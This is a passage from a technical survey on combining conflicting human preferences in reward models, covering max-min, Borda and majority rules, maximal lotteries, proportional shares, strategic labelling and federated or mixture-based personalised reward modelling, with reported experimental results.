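| Policy trained with | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
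| One reward model, 10:1 majority | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Max-min beat the 10:1 model by ten to fifteen points, but it apparently also trained on equal numbers of people from each group. Its lead over the single model trained on equal groups was eight points for one pair and two or three for the others. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The results suggest that balanced data matters at least as much as the max-min rule.

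Critics often object that max-min gives a small group a veto. In the summary example, it would choose medium even if long summaries were worth 100 points to group A, because medium gives C one point and long gives C nothing. Defenders can reply that this is the purpose of a minimum standard, which is reasonable when the worst-off group faces serious harm but less convincing when the group merely prefers a different length. The average also protects a minority whose loss is large enough. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. That answer loses under the average reward but wins under the Borda count.

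A more technical objection, from the weighted-sum theorem, is that the algorithm compares the groups' raw average rewards, so an arbitrary constant in one reward model can determine which group the algorithm protects. Taking the minimum of several scores has the same weakness.

Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy sets the zero points, but it can change which policy max-min chooses. Suppose the starting policy writes short, medium and long summaries equally often. For any change to the policy, A and B's combined gain is twice C's loss, or their combined loss is twice C's gain. No change helps all three groups, so max-min leaves the policy as it was. Max-min chose medium in the earlier table only because each group's zero was its least favourite length.

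### Majority rules and cycles

Others would settle a conflict by majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that a Borda count can overrule a majority. For example, suppose two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue, but across all pairwise comparisons red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, so a pooled reward model would favour red. If green weren't an option, blue would win by three votes to two.

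A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. Developers sometimes replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into a count of majority victories, and blue then wins in the colour example.

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. Suppose that a third of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores can match these majorities, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

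*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, some set of scores matches all the majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In a simulation with three answers, about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings produced a cycle. The paper also proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

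That last result assumes that each person's ranking is largely random and that no answer is overwhelmingly popular. Real preferences usually have more structure. If everyone has a favourite length and likes summaries less the further they are from it, majority preferences about length can't form a cycle. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if some good answer beats all of them. Cycles are a serious problem for a reward model that is supposed to follow majorities, but not for one that averages rewards, because averaging isn't meant to match every majority.

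Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which handle cycles by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. A lottery $p$ over answers is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\,z\sim q}\big[P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)\big] \ge 0.$$

People prefer a maximal lottery's answers to any rival lottery's at least as often as they prefer the rival's. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it. In the cycle above, it selects each answer a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning, which trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against any rival policy, approximates a maximal lottery. Nash learning needs a model that predicts preferences between pairs of answers, because scores for single answers can't represent a cycle.

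One objection to majority rule is that it ignores how much people care. In the summary example, the lottery always picks medium, even though medium beats each alternative with only 50.3% of choices. But Halpern and colleagues describe a result about the average reward that each rule achieves in the worst case. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. When $\eta$ is large, the best possible average reward can be up to about $\eta/2$ times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$. So majority rule makes sense even for someone who cares about average reward, provided the data are anonymous. If each group has a reliable reward model, the average can be calculated directly instead.

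### Shares in proportion to population

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a policy that fully optimises a pooled reward model always gives the majority's answer, as does a maximal lottery. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny shift in opinion can then reverse the policy completely. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. The simplest way to do this is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer.

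Anonymous pairwise data don't determine those shares exactly, but they put an upper limit on each. If only 30% of people prefer an answer to some rival, at most 30% can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues compute this limit for every answer and make the answer's probability proportional to it. In the summary example, suppose that everyone chooses the length they score higher and that C's people split evenly between short and long. The limits are then 1/3 for short, 2/3 for medium and 1/3 for long, so the method gives medium a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, although the true shares are a third each. A developer who has a separate reward model for each group and knows the groups' sizes could come closer to the true shares.

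Giving each group a proportional share reduces overall approval. Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A film chosen by the Borda rule was preferred to a random one 77.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a film chosen by the proportional method. A rule can't fully achieve both proportionality and overall approval, because one that always picks the Condorcet winner gives every other group's favourite a probability of zero.

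Proportional shares may frustrate individual users. Someone in group B who wants short summaries would get one only a third of the time. Over many conversations, though, every group gets some of what it wants, which seems fair in matters of taste. Proportional shares are a poor way to settle questions of fact or safety, where giving a false or dangerous answer 5% of the time is hard to defend.

### Strategic labelling

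People who know how a developer will combine their labels may label dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to encourage this. In the colour example, the three people who want blue could pretend to prefer green to red. Red's total would fall from seven to four, green's would rise to five, and blue would win with six.

Average reward has a different weakness, since it treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. A group that honestly chooses one answer 73% of the time has a gap of 1. If its members agreed to choose that answer 99% of the time, they could raise the gap to 4.6 and gain far more influence over the average. Giving every group the same range of scores limits this tactic, but members can still exaggerate some preferences relative to others. Under max-min, a group could gain by making its situation look worse than it is.

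Kim and colleagues measured how much a group of film viewers could raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under the Borda rule, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under a version of their own method that gives extra weight to popular films. They prove that, under their method, a group with a share $w$ of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$. This limit is loose, since a group with 20% of the population could in theory reach 60%, but the Borda rule and maximal lotteries have no such limit below 100%.

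These gains require a whole group to know the rule and coordinate. Paid contractors who label unrelated prompts have little reason to do either. The risk is greater when the labellers are also the users, or when organisations train their own reward models and submit them for merging.

### What one score leaves out

Once the developer has chosen the groups, their weights and a common scale, an averaged score can rank any set of answers by a definite standard. But it doesn't record how the groups' scores differ. In the example, short summaries average 4/3 because one group gives them 4 and the other two give them 0, but they would also average 4/3 if all three groups gave them 4/3. A policy trained on the average would treat the two cases alike, although only in the first would two groups get a summary they don't want.

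Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested these models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without including which instruction each labeller had followed. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. This drop showed that the combined labels followed different standards.

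The ranges can also make a policy more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. Using the low end in effect gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least, so it shares some of the advantages and drawbacks of max-min.

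Asking the same people again can distinguish misreadings from conflict, and it also helps separate disagreement from indifference. Suppose a population splits evenly between two answers, and each person judges the pair twice, independently. If everyone is indifferent, they will repeat their choice half the time. If half the people prefer one answer by four points and half prefer the other by as much, they will repeat their choice about 96% of the time.

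A wide range of scores still doesn't show which group prefers which response. To find out, a developer has to record which group gave each label and keep the groups' separate reward models after merging them.

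## Reward models for groups that disagree

A developer who has kept the groups separate can use the averaged model as a starting point that each group or user trains further on their own comparisons, rather than giving everyone the same average. In the clearest test so far, an averaged model that predicted opposed groups' choices no better than chance reached 93% accuracy after ten steps of this further training. The test used federated averaging, which averages models repeatedly during training, unlike the one-off merges described above.

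### Federated averaging

Federated averaging trains one model on data that stays with its owners, the clients. A client might be a hospital or one person's phone. A server sends the current model to a few clients, each client trains its copy on its own comparisons for a number of steps, and the server averages the weights they send back:

$$\theta^{(r)} = \sum_{c \in S_r} w_c\,\theta_c^{(r)}.$$

Here $S_r$ is the set of clients in round $r$, $\theta_c^{(r)}$ is the model that client $c$ returns, and $w_c$ is that model's coefficient, often proportional to the number of comparisons the client holds. The next clients receive the new average, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of rounds. To save bandwidth, clients usually train and send only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen base model.

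*WARM* averages reward models once, after training. By then, models trained by opposed groups may have moved far apart. In federated averaging, every copy restarts from the latest average each round, which keeps the copies close together and lets each client build on what the others have contributed.

The method behaves more like pooling when clients take few local steps per round, and more like merging when they take many. With one step of plain gradient descent per round, averaging the clients' new weights is the same as averaging their gradients, so the result matches a training step on pooled data. With a single round of thousands of local steps, the method is an ordinary merge.

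### Forty clients with opposed tastes

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one answer was elementary and the other at PhD level. For the rest, one was humorous and the other wasn't. They simulated 40 clients, each with 650 comparisons of each kind, and divided them into four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes. The clients' preferences were therefore evenly split on every comparison.

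The models were adapters on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained for 30 steps, with 16 comparisons per step. (The network reads both answers together and returns a number for each, so it is a close relative of the reward models described so far, which score one answer at a time.)

The researchers compared the federated model with a model trained on the pooled data and with four separate models, each trained on one true group's data. Every client then trained its starting model on its own comparisons for ten steps.

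| Starting model | Accuracy before local training | Accuracy after ten steps | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated average | 50.40% | 93.45% | 92% |
| Pooled model | 50.45% | 52.15% | 21% |
| Separate model for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% | 26% |

Any single model scores 50% on average when the clients split evenly on every comparison, so the 50% in the first row isn't evidence against averaging. But that average hides large differences between groups. The federated model started at about 20% for clients who wanted elementary, serious answers and about 80% for clients with the opposite tastes, so a client who used it without local training could do much worse than guessing.

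The federated model finished only two points ahead of the group models, which were already at 92% with no local training. The more useful finding is that clients reached the same level without anyone knowing which group they belonged to. Clients learned more slowly alone, reaching only 58% after 80 steps in a later set of runs where each trained a fresh adapter on its own data.

An earlier version of the study appears in Kim (2026), *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, a doctoral dissertation by the same first author. In that version too, one shared model was a better starting point than several models for clusters of clients. Kim also varied the number of local steps per round. With one step, federated and pooled training produced similar starting models, as the argument above would predict, and the advantage of federated training grew as the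 number of steps rose to 30. Each client's copy apparently has to adapt to that client's preferences before the server averages the copies. When Kim made the learning rate ten times smaller, most of the advantage disappeared.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Kim and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that each client's model has to learn: how to detect humor, and whether its client prefers humorous answers. Every model needs the first ability, so averaging reinforces it, while the opposite preferences cancel. Local training then only has to teach each model its client's preference.

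The same is true in the simplified two-layer model of weight averaging. The merged first layer still detects humour at full strength, and only the second layer's weights on humour cancel, so a client has to change only the second layer.

The score gaps fit this account. When the federated model was wrong, it favoured the wrong answer by 2.3 points on average, compared with 15.8 for the pooled model, and local training has to close that gap before a prediction changes. The researchers also found that one training step changed the gradient only about a tenth as much for the federated model as for the others, so successive steps added up instead of undoing each other. This evidence is still indirect, and a more direct test would check how easily humour can be read from the averaged network's internal features.

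The pooled model's large gaps probably come from memorisation, though. When people split evenly, their opposing labels should cancel out and leave a gap of zero. A gap of 15.8 means the model predicts one contrary choice in seven million, when half the clients disagree. Forty clients with 650 comparisons of each kind account for all 26,000 prompts of that kind, so each prompt probably had one label from one client. A network can memorise those labels without learning that people are divided.

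If so, the experiment may be unfair to pooling. A pooled model that stopped training earlier might have small gaps and adapt just as quickly. But Zhang and colleagues also found overconfidence on contested questions in real data, even when they trained reward models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

### When the groups are unequal

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5, so that 30 clients preferred elementary answers and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. Preferences for humour remained evenly split. After 200 rounds, the federated model scored 61.80% before any local steps and 61.75% after ten.

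A single model can score at most 62.5% here, by predicting the majority's preference on difficulty (75%) and either group's preference on humour (50%). The federated model had therefore become a nearly perfect model of the majority. Where it was wrong, the average gap was 27 points. The first local step moved 97% of those predictions in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

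To remedy the problem, the researchers changed which clients took part, drawing one from every group and a fifth at random in each round. The resulting model started at 54.95% and reached 92.35% after ten steps.

They conclude that an uneven split stops the opposing preferences from cancelling out. The dissertation used groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5, arranged so that both tastes were still evenly split, and the shared model remained the best starting point. Uneven group sizes therefore seem harmless if each preference has equal support.

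But an uneven split can't be the whole explanation. The model predicted about 98% of the choices of clients who liked elementary, humorous answers, so it strongly favoured humour, even though clients were split 20 to 20 on it. A three-to-one majority also shouldn't produce such a large reward gap, because under the Bradley-Terry loss the gradients from the majority and minority labels cancel at a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Ten local steps could easily have reversed a gap of that size. The model was far more confident than the labels justified, and a lower learning rate or earlier stopping might have helped as much as equal sampling did.

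Longer training also helped. After 400 rounds, ordinary federated averaging's score rose from 55.60% to 90.55% with ten local steps and to 93.80% with 80. Equal sampling gave 92.35% and 93.75% at those settings, so its remaining advantage was speed. Oddly, more training made the model favour the majority less, and these figures come from a single random seed, so the result needs to be replicated.

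Sampling the groups equally requires knowing which clients belong to each group. The researchers' method, FedGD, estimates this during the first half of training. The server maintains several models, and every 20 rounds each client tests all of them on held-out comparisons and joins the group whose model has the lowest loss. Halfway through training, the server stops changing the groups, discards these models and trains a new model from scratch, sampling the groups equally.

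With four models, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. With two, it separated clients only by difficulty, presumably because that was the only taste with an uneven split, but it still reached 91.0% after ten local steps. The comparisons stay on the clients' devices, but each client's group is visible to the server and reveals something about the client's preferences.

### Thirty-four real annotators

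The same researchers tested 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy after 240 local steps.

| Starting model | Qwen2, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 54.6% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Pooled model | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Federated average | 63.0% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| FedGD | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

The order is encouraging, but the gains from local training are small. On Gemma 2, local training added 0.2 points to the federated average and 2.1 to FedGD. FedGD's lead over the federated average is 15 to 30 of the 1,700 test comparisons, and this result also comes from one seed.

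On the smallest model, the standard deviation of accuracy across annotators was 6.8 points for FedGD and 9.1 for the federated average. Each annotator had only 50 test comparisons, so at 64% accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FedGD's spread is therefore no evidence that it was more accurate for some annotators than for others. The federated average's spread is wider than chance would usually produce, so its accuracy probably did differ between annotators.

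This test also involved little conflict. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same dataset and notes that its labellers met occasionally to agree on standards. That fits the federated average's accuracy of 61% before any local training, compared with 50% in the simulation. Because the real labellers mostly agreed, the evidence on strong conflict comes only from simulated clients.

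The simulation favoured a shared start because all clients cared about the same two features, and each pair of answers was written to differ in one of them. Real groups may use different criteria. Averaging can then weaken the detection of a feature that only one group's clients have learned, and a client from that group would have to relearn partly how to detect the feature, as well as whether to reward or penalise it.

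Preferences also depend on context. Someone may enjoy jokes in a wedding speech but hate them in medical advice, so they would have to supply comparisons for both settings. Even in the simulation, ten local steps used 160 comparisons, more than twice as many as the median labeller in the Community Alignment dataset provided. The study measured only how well the models predicted choices, so it is unknown how a policy trained on one of these personal reward models would behave.

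### Clustering clients and taking a vote

FedBiscuit, an earlier method from Wu and colleagues, trains a separate selector for each cluster of clients. A selector is a model that reads two answers and picks one. After a warm-up, every client tests all the selectors on held-out comparisons and joins the cluster whose selector has the lowest loss, subject to a rule that keeps the clusters equal in size. Each cluster then trains its selector by federated averaging, and the clients regroup regularly. Finally, the selectors vote on pairs of answers written by a language model, and the winning answers become training data for DPO.

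The results don't clearly favour clustering. The table shows how often a Gemma policy's summaries beat human-written ones, as judged by another language model. Before training, its summaries won 67.3% of the time.

| Selectors built on | One selector | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, 2B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

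Wu and colleagues say the single selector succeeded because the labellers agreed, and argue that clustering does better on question answering. In their question-answering test, three selectors raised a Llama 2 policy's win rate against GPT-4 to 5.6%, compared with 5.3% for one selector, but the margins of error overlap. With a Gemma policy and the same prompts, the single selector did better, with a win rate of 4.6% compared with 4.0% for three. The 200 simulated clients differed mainly in the subjects of their questions, so it didn't test conflicting preferences either.

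Regrouping also adds traffic, because every client has to receive every selector. With 40 clients, four selectors and regrouping every 20 rounds, as in Kim and colleagues' 400-round runs, regrouping sends out about 3,200 selectors, compared with 2,000 in the ordinary training rounds.

The vote is the method's main weakness when groups conflict. If two of three selectors favour elementary answers, the policy's training data do not reflect the third selector's preference. The equal-size rule can also put clients with opposing preferences in the same cluster. If 30 clients want elementary answers and 10 want PhD-level ones, three equal clusters have 13 or 14 members each. Even if all ten clients who want PhD-level answers are in one cluster, it also includes three or four who want elementary answers.

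Kim and colleagues tested a version without the vote, in which each client took its cluster's model and trained it further. With equal groups, this version reached 66.9% after ten local steps, far below the 91% or more from models of the true groups. Poor clusters may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, because in the dissertation similar clustering recovered all four groups and the shared model still overtook the cluster models after about ten steps.

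### Averaging policies

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) averages policies instead of reward models. Each client adds its own human feedback, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, to a basic reward. It then trains a copy of the shared policy on the total and returns only the change in the policy's weights.

In one experiment, the system predicted whether each of ten film viewers would rate a film highly. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. The rank correlation between predictions and individual tastes ranged from 0.06 for one viewer to 0.61 for another, so despite the good average, the system had hardly learned to predict at least one viewer's tastes. In another experiment, five clients trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Each client gave sentiment a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 and gave fluency the remainder. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68, but all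 the clients valued both qualities, so their preferences differed only in emphasis.

In the researchers' theory, as $\lambda$ grows, the clients' policies diverge from the shared one in proportion to $\lambda^2$, and the shared policy's performance on the basic reward falls in proportion to $\lambda$. Clients exchange a policy every round, but the process produces no reward model that a developer could later inspect or reweight. Fan and colleagues also note that sharing only weight changes doesn't formally guarantee privacy, which would require an additional technique such as differential privacy.

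### Routing to one client's reward model

A router avoids averaging by choosing one client's reward model for each answer. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains and keeps its own reward model, which can have any architecture. The clients then jointly train a small router by federated averaging. Each client labels its examples with its own number as the correct destination, so the router learns to recognise whose data an example resembles.

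During policy training, the server sends each new answer to the client the router has picked and gets back a standardised score. The router keeps learning from whether its choices seem to help the policy. In the main test, one client specialised in questions about diagrams, another in questions about books, maps and posters, and the third in questions about the positions of objects. The table shows the policy's accuracy on these subjects and on a wider set that adds eight subjects no client had covered.

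| Reward used to train the policy | Clients' three subjects | All eleven subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 76.4% | 62.4% |
| Router | 80.0% | 70.1% |
| Router, no updates during policy training | 68.4% | 62.8% |
| Router, scores not standardised | 62.1% | 54.2% |
| Federated average of the reward models | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of the reward models' scores | 62.7% | 61.1% |

Both kinds of averaging left the policy worse on the clients' own subjects than before training. The router did much better, but only with both of its extra components.

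The clients have to stay online to score answers, and the server has to send them the images. This takes less traffic than repeatedly exchanging whole reward models, but not necessarily less than exchanging adapters. In a privacy test, an attack that used the returned scores to guess which comparisons a client had trained on did no better than chance. In an earlier version of the method by Lu and colleagues, each client downloaded every other client's reward model and trained the router to predict the client's own choices.

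The clients in these tests differed in subject matter rather than preferences. The router doesn't use any information about who is asking, so if two clients have judged the same answers and prefer opposite ones, it has no basis for choosing between them. To handle conflicting groups, a router would need information about the user. The router can also send two answers to the same question to different clients, so that the server compares one client's score with another's. Standardising scores over each client's training data doesn't remove offsets that vary by prompt.

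### Mixtures that look for hidden groups

Mixture models try to find the groups from the labels. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several reward models at once, along with a network that sets their weights $w_k(x)$ for each prompt. The predicted probability is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b)\big).$$

The mixture averages the models' predicted win rates rather than their scores. If two equally weighted models give score gaps of 4 and −1 between the first answer and the second, averaging the scores gives a gap of 1.5, which predicts that 82% of people choose the first answer. The mixture averages the two models' win rates for that answer, 98% and 27%, and predicts 63%, which is right if each model describes half the population.

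A second stage adjusts the weights using a few comparisons with context, such as a user's instructions. After each choice, a model's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that choice, raised to a power that sets how fast the weights change. With a power of 1, two equally weighted models that gave the choice 80% and 20% would have new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second such choice, the weights would be 0.94 and 0.06. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context, so it can handle new requests without retraining the reward models.

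Shen and colleagues report that the full method matched methods with much more detailed supervision. But the "groups" in their main training data were qualities such as helpfulness. They had converted the separate ratings for each quality into one anonymous set of choices, and left out pairs on which the ratings for all the qualities agreed. A developer would also need to gather all the comparisons in one place, so the method can't be used where labels have to stay private.

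Anonymous preference labels can look the same whether people are divided or indifferent, so the groups a mixture model finds may reflect its assumptions more than real differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity that arises when people with no clear preference still have to pick an answer. It proves that these forced choices don't provide enough information for decisions that depend on why people disagree, and considers what developers can learn by letting people abstain.

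Linking several choices to the same person provides much better evidence. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden description of each annotator and feeds it to a shared reward model. In a toy problem with four kinds of annotator, standard training averaged their reward functions, while this method recovered each one. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the method to clients that can't share their comparisons.

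In *PrefMoE*, Yuan and colleagues also train several reward models on one shared network, but their gating network weights the models according to the robot's behaviour in each clip. The combined estimate may resist noise better than a single model, but it gives a clip the same reward for every annotator, even when two annotators have opposed preferences.

### Choosing between one model, several models and a shared start

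No experiment has compared all these options on real groups in strong conflict. The following procedure is a judgement from the evidence above.

1. Find out whether there is a conflict by collecting repeated labels on shared comparisons, as described earlier. If people disagree with each other hardly more than they disagree with themselves, train one shared model. Pool the data if the rules allow it, and use federated averaging if they don't.

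2. If there is a conflict and users' groups are known, train one reward model per group, provided each group has enough data. Choose the model by the user's group and not by the subject of the question. For a small group, also try starting from the shared federated model and training it on the group's combined comparisons. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this could work well, although they trained it only on individual clients' data.

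3. If the groups are unknown but each user can supply a hundred or more comparisons, use a shared start with local training. Before deploying it, look at the starting model's accuracy for each user and at its score gaps where it is wrong. Gaps of two or three points were easy to reverse in the simulation, and gaps of 27 were not. If the gaps are large, try a lower learning rate, or estimate the groups as FedGD does and sample them equally.

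4. If each user can supply only a handful of choices, leave the reward models' weights alone. Use the choices to set coefficients over a small library of existing models, much as Bayesian pairwise merging does for policies. The library can come from groups that did provide enough labels.

5. If a user supplies nothing, don't fall back on the untrained shared start. Its leanings on contested questions are partly accidental, as the range from 20% to 80% in the simulation showed. These users need a model whose weighting of the groups someone has deliberately chosen, which brings back the fairness questions about averages, majorities and minimum standards.

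6. Check that local training helps. On the real annotators, it lowered the accuracy of the clustered models from 59.1% to 57.1%. Fifty held-out comparisons leave a margin of error of about 14 points for one user, so make this decision from many users' results together, and keep the shared model for anyone whose accuracy falls by much more than that.
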